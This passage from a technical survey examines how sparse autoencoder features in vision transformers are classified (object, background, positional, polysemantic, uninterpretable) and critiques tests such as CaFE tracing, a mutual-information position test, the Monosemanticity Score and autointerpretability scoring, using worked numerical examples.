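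Gale and colleagues accept that the butterfly unit responds to something more common in Monarchs than in other classes. A unit can therefore be informative about an object without being a detector for it. Bau and colleagues provide the best evidence of how informative such units can be. In a VGG-16 network trained only to name scenes, they found a unit that separates aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and specificity, so this corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. By this measure, the unit that Bau and colleagues call an aeroplane detector is less selective than the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues decline to call a detector, although the two teams used different test images.

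The networks also rely on these units. The four units that matter most for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important lowered it to 53.5% (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy over all scenes barely changed. Across all 365 scene classes, removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average. The scene network therefore depends on a few units for each class, but this doesn't show that each unit detects an object, because the researchers chose the units by their effect on accuracy. Units that mattered to many classes tended to match a labelled concept more closely.

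The two teams disagree mainly about what a detector is, and Gale and colleagues call the required level of selectivity a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is a threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At its best threshold, the butterfly unit fails this test if we count images, because other images vastly outnumber Monarchs, but passes if we compare rates, because its hit rate must be at least 82% and its false-alarm rate at most 18%. When classifying features, it is safer to use "object" for what a feature's top images show and "detector" only for features with a reported hit rate and false-alarm rate.

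### Everything but the main object

A "background" feature responds to everything except the main object, so a feature that responds only to sky belongs under "object", even though most people would call the sky behind a bird background. The two kinds of feature look the same if all the top images show birds or aeroplanes in flight, because sky is then all that surrounds the main object. An Elsewhere feature for birds, a type that Fel and colleagues found to depend on the object it surrounds, would also look the same in these images.

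Three pictures would distinguish them. The table shows where each feature should be active if its label is right.

| Picture | Sky feature | Background feature | Elsewhere feature for birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird on a beach | Sky only | Sky, sea and sand | Sky, sea and sand |
| A cup in front of a wall | Nowhere | The wall and table | Nowhere |
| An empty sky | The whole picture | Unclear | Nowhere |

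The land and water features in Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, raise the same question. They used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and a model that relies on the background goes wrong when a waterbird appears on land or a landbird on water. To find the features for one kind of background, the researchers compared average activations:

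$$F^{l} = \Big\{\, j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\big[f^{l}_j(x)\big] > \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\bar A}}\big[f^{l}_j(x)\big] + \tau \Big\}$$

$D_A$ is the set of images with a water background, $D_{\bar A}$ is the set with a land background, and $f^l_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$ in layer $l$ on image $x$. The set $F^l$ contains the features whose average activation is higher on water than on land by more than the margin $\tau$. The researchers then set these features to zero and measured CLIP's accuracy again. They did this separately for each layer and chose the margin on a validation set.

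If the chosen features represent the background, removing them should help most in the group where CLIP does worst. Removing them in the third of twelve layers raised accuracy in that group the most, from 22.4% to 24.6%. Accuracy rose in only five layers, and removing CLIP's original neurons in the same way didn't raise it in any. When the researchers allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, the sixth layer gave the best result, 36.6%. Guessing between two kinds of bird would be right about 50% of the time, so the background was evidently still misleading CLIP.

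For comparison, the researchers suppressed features for blond hair in pictures of faces, and this worked best in the eighth and ninth layers. They suggest that diffuse features such as land and water may be easiest to separate in early layers, before they mix with others, and localised features such as hair in later layers. This is still a hypothesis, because there was only one example of each kind and the gains for the backgrounds were so small.

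A feature for water is an object feature, like one for ground, because it covers a recognisable surface. The top images in the paper show land and water scenes, but these features don't belong in the "background" class, which requires a feature to cover whatever surrounds the main object. A water feature would probably also respond to a photograph of a lake with no bird, where the water is the main subject. In Waterbirds, "background" describes the water's role in the task. The selection rule could also pick up features for the colour blue or for boats, if these are more common in the water pictures.

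That definition is difficult to apply to a forest, a crowded market or an empty beach, because such pictures have no main object to exclude. A background feature might be active everywhere in them or nowhere, and either response would fit the definition. The 2025 team trained and evaluated its SAEs on ImageNet, which labels each photograph with the name of one object, so the problem may have been rare. It would be more common with photographs of scenes, such as a bedroom with a bed, a lamp and a window, where labellers may disagree about which, if any, is the primary object. Including some pictures without a main object in the display would help distinguish a true background feature from one for sky or walls, but the scheme would first need a rule for what counts as the main object.

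### Where a feature is active and what causes it

So far, the tests have mostly used the place where a feature is active as a guide to what it represents. As the "Despair" feature showed, attention can make that guide misleading. Han and colleagues trace the real causes with a method called Causal Feature Explanation, or CaFE:

1. Take a feature and the position where it is most active in an image.
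2. Pass a relevance score back from the feature through the SAE's encoder to the vision transformer.
3. At each layer, divide the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed, including inputs that arrived through attention.
4. Continue back to the image, where every patch receives a score.

The high-scoring patches are the activation's effective receptive field. Han and colleagues could also use other attribution methods for these steps, but AttnLRP, the method described here, worked best.

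They check the scores with an insertion test, which adds patches to a blank image in order of importance. The summary score is the area under the curve of the feature's activation as patches are added. For example, an invented feature might reach an activation of 10 after four patches. If the activation after each patch is 6, 9, 10 and 10, the average is 87.5% of the maximum. If another order of the same patches gives 1, 2, 4 and 10, the average is only 42.5%. The first order is better because it adds the most important patches earlier.

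Across the layers of CLIP, CaFE's patch order scored much higher than an order based on activation, and modestly higher even for features whose location already matched their meaning. This is good evidence that the traced patches matter more than the active ones. However, a few patches on a blank canvas make an unusual picture, which the network may process differently from a photograph.

The share of displaced features, which peaks at about 14% in layer 22, is uncertain. Han and colleagues acknowledge that judging them by hand is subjective. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it consisted of the first 100 features of a Matryoshka SAE. These features tend to be more general than later ones because they have to reconstruct the activations without their help. The share among all features in layer 22 could be higher or lower. The few displaced features before layer 9 were all active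 only on the class token.

Tracing a feature's causes can change its class as well as its description. The table applies the eleven-class definitions to two CaFE examples and to the Elsewhere feature for rabbits.

| Feature | Label from the heatmap | What the activation depends on | Class by location | Class by cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Despair" | Floor | Spilled pills together with a frowning face | Object | Semantic |
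| "Roaring face" | Open mouth | The eyes and nose as well as the mouth | Object | Object, or semantic if the expression matters |
| Elsewhere, for rabbits | Everything around the rabbit | The presence of a rabbit | Background | Object |

If a labeller used only the heatmap, the "roaring face" feature might stay in the same class, because a mouth and a face are both objects, but "despair" would be counted as an object and the rabbit feature as a background. The definition of "background" favours location because it is based on the area a feature covers. To exclude the rabbit feature, it would have to require that a feature stays active when the main object changes.

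Errors of this kind probably affect background labels most. Earlier research found that the abnormally large patch vectors that tend to appear in dull parts of the background hold information about the whole image but lose detail about the patch itself. Ro and colleagues tested how closely these vectors are tied to their location by applying their shifted crops to 1,000 images and comparing where CLIP's attention fell within the shared part. In one CLIP model, the attention moved by an average of 2.5 patch widths for ordinary patches and 5.4 for patches with abnormally large vectors. A feature that is active mainly on these large vectors could look like a background feature in every top image, even though the patch of wall or sky where it is active would have little to do with its meaning.

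A feature that is active on the right object may still depend partly on something that only tends to appear with that object. In the supervised ViT, a late feature for freight cars draws on earlier features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti, but a freight car need not have any. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested the effect of such misleading features by removing one for each of seven ImageNet classes. The model became better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the misleading cue, and its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The freight-car feature still belongs under "object", but its description should mention the graffiti.

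Tracing every feature this way would take a lot of computation, because each one needs forward and backward passes through the network for several images. A labelling team could limit the work to late layers and to features whose heatmaps fall on plain floor, wall or sky. It could then record the location and the cause separately, so that readers can count the classes by either one.

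## Positional features

A positional feature fires at the same place in every image, whatever the image shows there, so recording its location and cause separately makes little difference. For example, a feature for the top row of patches might fire on clouds in one photograph, a ceiling in another and the rim of a lampshade in a third.

Labellers can recognise a positional feature only if the display shows where each patch lies in its image. When the patches are cut out and placed side by side, they appear to have nothing in common, and labellers would probably mark the feature "uninterpretable". A row of heatmaps lets them see that the same strip lights up in every picture.

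In photographs, sky is usually at the top, ground at the bottom and the main object near the middle. A feature for sky can therefore produce a row of heatmaps very similar to that of a positional feature, and telling the two apart is the main difficulty with this class.

### Where they come from

Attention on its own treats the patches of an image as an unordered set, so a vision transformer needs an added signal to distinguish the top of an image from the bottom. Many models use an absolute position encoding, which has one vector for each place in the grid, and add this vector to the patch's own vector before the first layer. Because the vector for a given place is identical in every image, an SAE can reconstruct part of it with a feature that always fires there.

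*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) looked for positional features in four models with absolute position encodings. It found 20 in a supervised ViT, ten for rows and ten for columns, and between 18 and 24 in each of the other three. In the supervised model, nine of the row features and nine of the column features each cover a band one or two patches wide, and together the bands tile the grid in order. One row feature and one column feature are therefore enough to locate a patch almost exactly.

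The same study tested whether the models' spatial information depends on these features by setting them to zero in an early layer. From that layer onward, the score for spatial structure was 0.23 or lower in all four models. Zeroing the same number of other features, matched for how often and how strongly they fire, left the score close to its level under SAE reconstruction with no features zeroed. This is better evidence than heatmaps, because a sky feature could produce a similar heatmap, but removing it should not disrupt the layout of every image.

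Fel and colleagues found that positional information in DINOv2 compresses into two dimensions, which is consistent with the model encoding position as a pair of coordinates. This also suggests that the number of positional features is a poor measure of how much a model represents about position, since an SAE could divide the same two coordinates into ten bands each or into twenty.

### From rows to regions

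In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, positional features in the early layers tend to fire on particular rows, columns or patches, while those in deeper layers have more diffuse patterns. The team thinks this is probably because attention mixes positional information between patches. *VisualScratchpad* lists position among the simple properties that early CLIP features capture.

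The 2025 team added up the activations of all the position detectors it had found, and the total covered the whole grid. The team takes this as a sign that the model keeps a complete representation of position throughout the network. Full coverage is weaker evidence than the ordered bands, because a few broad, overlapping features could cover every patch without distinguishing neighbouring patches.

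In the supervised ViT, sharp position detectors in the first layer combine into a broader one in the second, which contributes to a fourth-layer feature for the left side of an object. The known features don't fully explain that feature, because part of its input comes from the SAE's error term, which is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The fourth-layer feature depends on position but isn't positional by the written definition, because its location moves with the object. Another circuit combines a bottom-of-frame detector with an object detector to form a feature for background at the bottom of the frame. That feature stays in one part of the frame but also depends on content. A labeller who sees only centred objects could easily call either feature positional.

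### The mutual-information test

To find position detectors automatically, the team computed the mutual information between a feature's firing and a patch's position. This measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the feature fires:

$$I(\text{act},\text{pos}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{pos}=1}^{T}\left[fr_n^{(\text{pos})}\log\frac{fr_n^{(\text{pos})}}{fr_n} + \big(1-fr_n^{(\text{pos})}\big)\log\frac{1-fr_n^{(\text{pos})}}{1-fr_n}\right]$$

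$T$ is the number of patches in an image. $fr_n^{(\text{pos})}$ is the share of images in which feature $n$ fires at a given position, and $fr_n$ is its firing rate over all positions. The first term in the brackets compares these two rates, and the second compares the rates of not firing. A term counts as zero if the rate multiplying its logarithm is zero. If the feature fires equally often at every position, every logarithm is zero and so is the score. The team counted a feature as a position detector if its score exceeded 0.05.

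The test and its cut-off come from research on language models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that, across varied text, fire only at the first few positions. It uses the score to find more such neurons, and takes a high score to mean that firing depends on position rather than content. That interpretation is less safe for photographs, because a patch's content depends partly on its position.

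Three invented features show the problem. Suppose that an image has 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and use natural logarithms.

The first feature always fires on the top row and nowhere else. Its overall rate is 14/196, or 1/14. Each of the 14 top positions contributes ln 14, and each of the other 182 contributes ln(14/13):

$$I = \frac{14\ln 14 + 182\ln(14/13)}{196} = \frac{36.95 + 13.49}{196} \approx 0.257$$

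The second feature responds to sky. It fires on 40% of patches in the top half and 2% in the bottom half, so its overall rate is 21%. The contributions are:

- each top-half position: 0.40 ln(0.40/0.21) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.79) = 0.0927
- each bottom-half position: 0.02 ln(0.02/0.21) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.79) = 0.1642

The halves are the same size, so the score is the average of the two numbers, about 0.128. The sky feature passes easily, even though it would stop firing at the top of the frame if a ceiling replaced the sky.

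The third feature always fires on one particular patch and nowhere else:

$$I = \frac{\ln 196 + 195\ln(196/195)}{196} = \frac{5.278 + 0.997}{196} \approx 0.032$$

This feature fits the definition perfectly but fails the test. Switching to base-2 logarithms would raise its score to 0.046, which is still too low.

### What a high or low score means

A feature's score can't exceed a maximum set by its overall firing rate:

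$$I_{\max} = -fr_n\ln fr_n - (1-fr_n)\ln(1-fr_n)$$

A feature reaches this maximum if position alone determines whether it fires. If a feature's firing rate is below about 0.9%, its maximum is under 0.05, so it cannot pass even if it depends only on position. Most SAE features are rare. In the SAE that Gu and colleagues trained, the average feature fires on only 0.2% of patches.

Dividing a score by its maximum removes this penalty. The table applies the correction to the three examples and two variations on them.

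| Invented feature | Overall firing rate | Score | Above 0.05? | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, in every image | 7.1% | 0.257 | Yes | 100% |
| Top row, in half of the images | 3.6% | 0.105 | Yes | 68% |
| Sky, on 40% of top-half and 2% of bottom-half patches | 21% | 0.128 | Yes | 25% |
| Rarer sky, on 4% and 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.011 | No | 11% |
| One patch, in every image | 0.5% | 0.032 | No | 100% |

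No cut-off on the original score can accept the single-patch feature and reject the common sky feature, because the sky feature scores four times as high. The corrected score ranks the single-patch feature higher. It needs plenty of data, though, because a feature that has fired only a few times will seem tied to the places where it happened to fire.

The cut-off of 0.05 is also stricter for models with smaller patches, which divide the image into a finer grid. A model with 32-pixel patches cuts a 224-pixel image into only 49 patches, so a perfect single-patch detector would score 0.100 and pass.

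The 2025 team reports that other reasonable thresholds give similar results because position detectors are clearly separated from the other features, so the exact value of 0.05 matters less. But a gap between high and low scores doesn't show what the high-scoring features respond to, and the common sky feature would pass any threshold up to 0.128.

False positives may still be uncommon in practice, because a content feature passes only if it is both common and strongly tied to one part of the frame. The sky feature in the example fires very often, and the rarer version fails by a wide margin. Missed detectors seem more likely than false positives in early layers, where the team describes some features as tied to specific patches. A detector has to cover at least two of the 196 patches to pass (two would score 0.057).

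The formula also ignores how strongly a feature fires, so a feature that is active on every patch, but twice as strongly on the left as on the right, would score zero. Plotting a feature's average activation at every position would reveal such a pattern, but the team did this only for features that had already passed.

A score above 0.05 therefore shows that a feature fires more often in some places than in others in the test images. The definition also requires the feature to be independent of image content, which the score doesn't establish.

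### Separating place from content

A better test would randomly shuffle the patches within each image and apply the same formula. Every position would then receive the same mixture of sky, ground and objects. If the sky feature responds to each patch on its own, it would fire on about 21% of patches at every position, and its score would fall to zero. The top-row feature would still score 0.257.

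Shuffling can disturb the network in other ways. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) cut images into square blocks, shuffled them and counted the active SAE features in a CLIP model. With the smallest blocks, the sixth layer had about 1,004 active features, compared with 966 for normal images. In the first three layers, the average changed by less than one. This suggests that shuffling is a cleaner control for early layers, although a similar number of active features doesn't guarantee that they are the same ones. A control for position should also move whole patches, but the smallest blocks were 28 pixels wide and the model's patches were 32, so the cuts ran through patches.

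Shifting the image is less disruptive for deeper features, which may need an intact scene. The researcher can take crops from different parts of a large photograph, so that the same content appears at several places in the frame. A positional feature should stay active at the same grid position, while a sky feature should move with the sky. The shift has to be larger than the region the feature covers, or a diffuse feature will appear to stay still whether it responds to position or content. Turning the picture upside down is a quick way to test features for sky and ground, but it would not distinguish a feature for central objects from a positional one, because those objects stay in the centre.

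Blank images can be used to test whether a feature responds to position, because they have no content. A positional feature should fire at its usual place on a plain grey image, but a feature for smooth surfaces might fire all over it, and one for clear sky might fire on plain blue. It would therefore be better to test several colours and check where the feature fires, not just whether it fires.

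Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs only on CLIP's activations for 1.3 million noise images, then searched ordinary photographs for those that activated each feature most. One third-layer feature fires on the last patch of each row, along the right-hand edge of the picture. The SAE can't have learned this pattern from the usual layout of photographs, such as sky at the top, because its training included no photographs.

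However, the same procedure also produced features for furry dogs and cheeseburgers in the sixth layer and for sharks in the eleventh, so firing on noise is not evidence that a feature is positional. A researcher would need to see the feature fire at the same place across different noise images.

### When position is part of the content

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 512 features on a model that reconstructs three-dimensional objects. The model represents each object as 4,096 vectors, each tied to a point sampled from the object. Most of the SAE's features fire in stripes along a single axis, across many objects. Each feature marks a region and is mostly either on or off, much like the row and column bands in vision transformers. The researchers had expected position to need only three continuous features, one per axis, with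 perhaps some others for precision.

Nearby points might produce similar activations even if the model didn't use these features, so the researchers intervened on the features. Removing a feature for one end of the z-axis (the vertical or depth axis) made shapes there disappear and reappear elsewhere. Replacing the feature for one region along the y-axis with the feature for another moved shapes into the second region without changing their form.

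The three-dimensional model's positional features are hard to fit to a definition that requires independence from content. In a photograph, a patch's pixels and its place in the grid are separate inputs, so a researcher can change one and hold the other fixed. But the three-dimensional model computes its position encodings from the points' coordinates, which also make up the object's shape. Here, "independent of content" can only mean that a feature fires in the same region for different objects, such as a chair and a car. Some of these features also fire in several separate stripes, so they count as positional only if a "fixed location" can have more than one part.

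## Polysemantic, miscellaneous and uninterpretable features

When a feature responds to several different kinds of picture, a labeller has to decide whether the pictures have anything in common. If no ordinary class in the eleven-class scheme fits, the labeller uses "polysemantic" for pictures that form distinct groups, "miscellaneous" for pictures with a visible similarity that no other class covers, and "uninterpretable" for pictures with no similarity.

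Whether a feature is miscellaneous depends on the list of classes. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, for example, would no longer be miscellaneous if someone added a class for changes in fine detail. The labels "uninterpretable" and "polysemantic" depend on the labeller. "Uninterpretable" means that a particular person, with a particular display and limited time, found no pattern. "Polysemantic" means that the labeller saw separate groups and couldn't think of a theme that unites them. Someone who later finds a theme will move the feature to another class, even though the feature hasn't changed.

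The number of examples the labeller sees also affects which label they choose. Suppose 90% of the images that strongly activate a feature show cats and the other 10% show cars. A random sample of nine of these images would contain no cars 39% of the time, and a sample of 16 would contain none 19% of the time. In those cases, the labeller would choose "object" with no reason to doubt it.

### Cats, cars, dogs and wolves

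The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts is the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. But a labeller might notice that both have two round, shiny things side by side above a wide mouth or grille, decide that the neuron detects this arrangement, and class it as "shape" or "miscellaneous". A researcher could test this by showing the neuron an owl's face, or a drawing of two discs above a bar. If it responds to these as strongly as to cats and cars, the arrangement explains the activation. If it responds only to cats and cars, "polysemantic" is the better label.

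*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for cellphones and rulers, which it calls unrelated concepts. But both are flat, oblong objects with straight edges, so a labeller could reasonably consider them related.

A feature for dogs and wolves is harder, because the two groups are so similar. Pictures of other animals, and of particular breeds, can help to decide:

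- If the feature also responds to foxes and coyotes, it represents dog-like animals and belongs under "object".
- If it responds to wolves and huskies but not to poodles, it represents a wolfish appearance, which is also a single theme.
- If it responds to wolves and poodles but not to huskies, it has two separate themes and is polysemantic.

The feature might instead respond to every dog and every wolf but to no other animal. English has two words for these animals, but many zoologists treat the dog as a subspecies of the grey wolf. Labellers could therefore disagree about whether the feature represents one concept or two, and more images would not resolve the disagreement.

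A workable rule is to call a feature polysemantic only if it responds to separate groups of images but not to images that fall between those groups or share their most obvious common property. This makes the label a testable claim rather than just a record that the labeller couldn't find a common theme.

### The gap between two objects

If a feature responds to the space between two objects, its top patches might show pieces of tablecloth, wall and sky. Heatmaps help only a little, because the highlighted region contains something different in each picture. The feature looks meaningless until someone notices that the region always has an object on either side.

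Once someone has named the pattern a feature responds to, it is easy to recognise and test. If the feature responds to the gap between two objects, for example, removing one object from the photograph should stop the response, even though the patches in the gap haven't changed. The feature then moves from "uninterpretable" to "semantic" or "miscellaneous".

Such a discovery can change the counts. If a team has marked 20 of a layer's 200 features as uninterpretable and six of them turn out to be gap features, relabelling those six lowers the uninterpretable share from 10% to 7%. A team that repeatedly reviews its work, as the 2025 team did, can make this correction, but a crowd worker who sees each feature only once can't.

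Labellers can also make the uninterpretable class too small. A few unrelated patches will sometimes share something by accident, such as a horizontal edge, and a labeller who is determined to find a pattern will mistake this for one. Mixing in some pages of randomly chosen patches would show how often this happens.

### The blind ratings

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also measured how readily people find patterns at each depth, using its blind test of neurons and SAE features with 640 displays per layer. Raters answered "yes" (scored as 1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) and briefly explained each answer. The protocol came from earlier work on language models.

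The researchers were used to looking for such patterns, so they had 16 students rate displays as well. They recruited the undergraduate and graduate students through an online community and paid each of them the minimum wage for about two hours of work.

Features scored higher than neurons at every layer with both groups, and scores were generally lowest in the middle layers. The paper calls the difference between features and neurons significant but shows the averages only in a chart, so the size of the difference is hard to report precisely.

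An average of this kind doesn't measure the share of interpretable features. A layer would score 0.7 if raters answered "yes" to 70% of the displays and "no" to the rest, but also if they answered "yes" to 40% and "maybe" to 60%. The scale also doesn't separate the residual classes, so the ratings can't be used to count polysemantic or uninterpretable features. A rater might answer "yes" for a polysemantic feature because it has two obvious groups, or "no" because it lacks a single meaning.

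The middle layers may have scored low because abstract features require more effort, as the researchers suggest, but limited time may also have contributed. At 200 features per layer, the 6,600 labelled features imply eleven layers per model, and 640 displays per layer make a set of 7,040. If the students divided one such set among themselves, each student rated 440 displays and had about 16 seconds per display.

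The display may also have helped less with features in the middle layers, because top patches are most useful for early features, while the class name and logit-lens reading are most useful for late ones. The SAEs may also have separated the middle layers less cleanly. The team found that deeper layers generally needed more features, or more active features at once, to reach the same reconstruction error, although this need fell again in the last two layers. The ratings aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but each would produce more "uninterpretable" labels in the middle of the network.

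### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach and colleagues use a formula instead of raters. Their Monosemanticity Score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, giving more weight to the images that activate it most:

$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of feature $k$ on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A separate vision model, usually DINOv2, turns each whole image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of image pairs instead. The paper's text describes a weighted average, however, and its reported scores, which go up to 1.00, make sense only with the division shown here.)

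Suppose three images activate a feature at 1, 1 and 0.2. The first two have a similarity of 0.8, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The numerator is 0.8 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.84, and the denominator is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the score is 0.6. The third image has less weight in the score because it activates the feature only weakly.

In the last layer of a CLIP model, the original neurons scored 0.0135 on average, while the features of an SAE four times as wide scored 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the type of SAE. Part of this gap may come from how often neurons and features are active. Most images activate an ordinary neuron to some extent, so its score is close to the average similarity of two random images, even if the images that activate it most all show the same thing. Very high scores can also be misleading. A score of 1.00 requires the images to be practically identical,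 which could happen if a feature is active on only a few near-duplicates.

To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed 71 Mechanical Turk workers a total of 1,000 pairs of neurons, including both original neurons and SAE features. Each neuron appeared as a grid of its 16 top images, and workers chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three workers judged each pair, and the majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

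People agreed with the score more often when the two features' scores were further apart. Agreement was 55.7% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9 (a table in the appendix gives 100% for that group). The researchers balanced the study across small and large differences, but small ones are more common among SAE features. The scores of last-layer features have a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, so two features chosen at random would typically differ by about 0.2, and people agreed with the score about two-thirds of the time at that difference. The score is therefore better for comparing whole SAEs, or for picking out extreme features, than for deciding which of two ordinary features is more monosemantic.

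### What the score does to lines and colours

The score compares whole images, so it should be low for a line or colour detector whose images otherwise differ. For example, the top images for a perfect vertical-line detector might be a kitchen, a lorry and a birdcage. DINOv2 would give these very different vectors, and the detector would score close to 0.01, the score for two random images.

A polysemantic feature can score much higher. Suppose that 20 images activate a feature equally, ten of cat faces and ten of car fronts, and that the similarity between two images is 0.7 within a group and 0.01 across groups. Of the 190 pairs, 90 are within a group, so the score is (90 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.01) / 190, or about 0.34. By this measure, the cat-and-car feature would be far more monosemantic than the line detector, and more monosemantic than the average SAE feature in CLIP's last layer.

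The paper's results by layer fit this prediction. With SAEs four times as wide as the layer, the average score was 0.04 to 0.05 in layer 11 of CLIP and 0.20 to 0.23 in layer 22. But features in layer 11 may also be more mixed, so the low averages don't prove that the score undervalues them. All these SAEs used the class token, which represents the whole image, and layer 11 is about halfway through the network. The experiments therefore don't cover early patch features, where the problem should be worst.

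The user study can't reveal the problem either, because it used only features and neurons from last layers and participants judged the similarity of whole images. A person shown a grid of koalas and a grid of kitchens, lorries and birdcages would choose the koalas as more similar, even if every picture in the second grid contained the same vertical line.

Comparing the top patches instead of the whole images would raise the scores of line detectors. A colour detector might still get a low score unless the vision model that measures similarity gives colour enough weight, because a patch of a red car and a patch of a red flower share only their colour. A low score is a poor reason to call a feature polysemantic, at least outside the late layers.

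### Predicting activations from a description

Another way to score a feature is to describe it in words and see how well the description predicts its activations. OpenAI researchers introduced this autointerpretability score for language models in 2023. In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to vision:

1. Train an SAE on the patch vectors of a vision model.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, write a caption for each square.
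3. Take ten images that strongly activate a feature. Give a language model, Gemma, the captions and activations for five of them, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give Gemma its own explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the feature's activation in every square.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

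A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are no better than guesses. In one configuration, the average score was 0.35. It fell to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions, so the score does depend on the content of the squares.

The researchers compared Gemma with people by surveying 16 participants, who explained two features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted their activations on a three-point scale for 20 images. The researchers analysed six of these images separately because they didn't activate the feature, which left nothing to correlate. On the other 14, Gemma's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Gemma also predicted better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

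This is limited support for the method, because the interval is wide and both features have simple names that most participants found. The survey doesn't show how Gemma compares with people on features for gaps or for one kind of corner, which are the most likely to be labelled "uninterpretable".

The main experiment compared the new score with six existing metrics. It covered 27 configurations, combining three vision models, three image collections and three types of SAE. Besides the Monosemanticity Score, the existing metrics were:

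- reconstruction quality
- density, the share of features active at once
- coherence, the greatest similarity between any two feature directions
- connectivity, the share of feature pairs that are ever active on the same image
- the out-of-distribution score, which measures how far the feature directions are from real patch vectors

Of the 21 pairs of metrics, only three had correlations stronger than 0.6 in either direction. The averages in the paper's table imply correlations of about 0.79 between density and the out-of-distribution score, −0.91 between density and coherence, and −0.87 between coherence and the out-of-distribution score. The researchers expected the opposite of the two negative correlations, because in theory SAEs should have both sparse features and low coherence. None of the three pairs includes the autointerpretability score or the Monosemanticity Score, which have a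 correlation of about −0.33 with each other, also calculated from the table.

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric of this kind can verify whether vision SAEs are interpretable. Their results support this caution but are weaker evidence about these two scores. The researchers used the printed formula for the Monosemanticity Score, which divides by the number of image pairs and so gives low values to rarely active features. In all nine combinations of model and image collection, the densest type of SAE scored highest and the sparsest scored lowest, so much of the variation may come from density.

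The SAEs were also unusually dense. In one type, about half of the features were active at once, and in the TopK type about 20% were, or nearly 2,500 per patch. The SAE that Gu and colleagues trained has only 32 active at once. The sparsest type, with 100 active features, had the best average autointerpretability score, 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the densest type and 0.08 for TopK. The poor result for TopK may not apply to the much sparser SAEs that researchers normally use.

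Each data point was also an average over many features in one SAE. The correlations therefore show whether an SAE that does well on one metric tends to do well on another, but not whether the two metrics favour the same individual features. They probably favour different features in many cases. The table gives the likely scores for four features if both methods work as intended.

| Feature | Class | Monosemanticity Score | Autointerpretability score |
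|---|---|---|---|
| Close-ups of koalas | Object | High | High |
| Cat faces and car fronts | Polysemantic | Moderate | High, if the explanation names both |
| Vertical lines in varied scenes | Line | Very low | Moderate, if the captions mention the lines |
| The gap between two objects | Semantic or miscellaneous | Low | Low, because each caption covers one square |

The autointerpretability score doesn't distinguish monosemantic features from polysemantic ones, because it measures whether words can predict a feature, and a description with "or" in it may predict a polysemantic feature very well. A low score is ambiguous, like the label "uninterpretable", since the captions, the language model or the feature may be at fault. The 4 × 4 grid makes low scores in early layers harder to interpret, because each square is 56 pixels wide and a line or corner may occupy only a small part of it.

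### Features with more than one dimension

So far, a feature has meant a single direction, which may represent one thing or several. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that many visual concepts need several directions at once. If so, one of these directions may look mixed when a labeller views it alone.

The usual example of a concept with internal variation is a tree, as Fel, Kowal and Byun explain in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a blog post about the same work. Trees vary in size, species and the colour of their leaves, and a single activation can't record all of these. The researchers therefore group directions into blocks:

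$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

$S$ is the small set of active blocks, $D_g$ holds the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a vector of $b$ numbers. The norm of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the individual numbers indicate which version. An SAE resembles the special case where $b$ is 1.

The researchers estimated how many dimensions a concept uses by giving each block up to 16 dimensions and measuring its stable rank. This is the total variation in the block divided by the variation along its strongest direction. If a block varies by 4, 4 and 1 along three directions, its stable rank is 9/4, or 2.25. In the last layer of DINOv3, the average stable rank settled at around three, however many dimensions the blocks were given. Blocks with two to four dimensions also described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did, including the bits needed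 to list which blocks were active.

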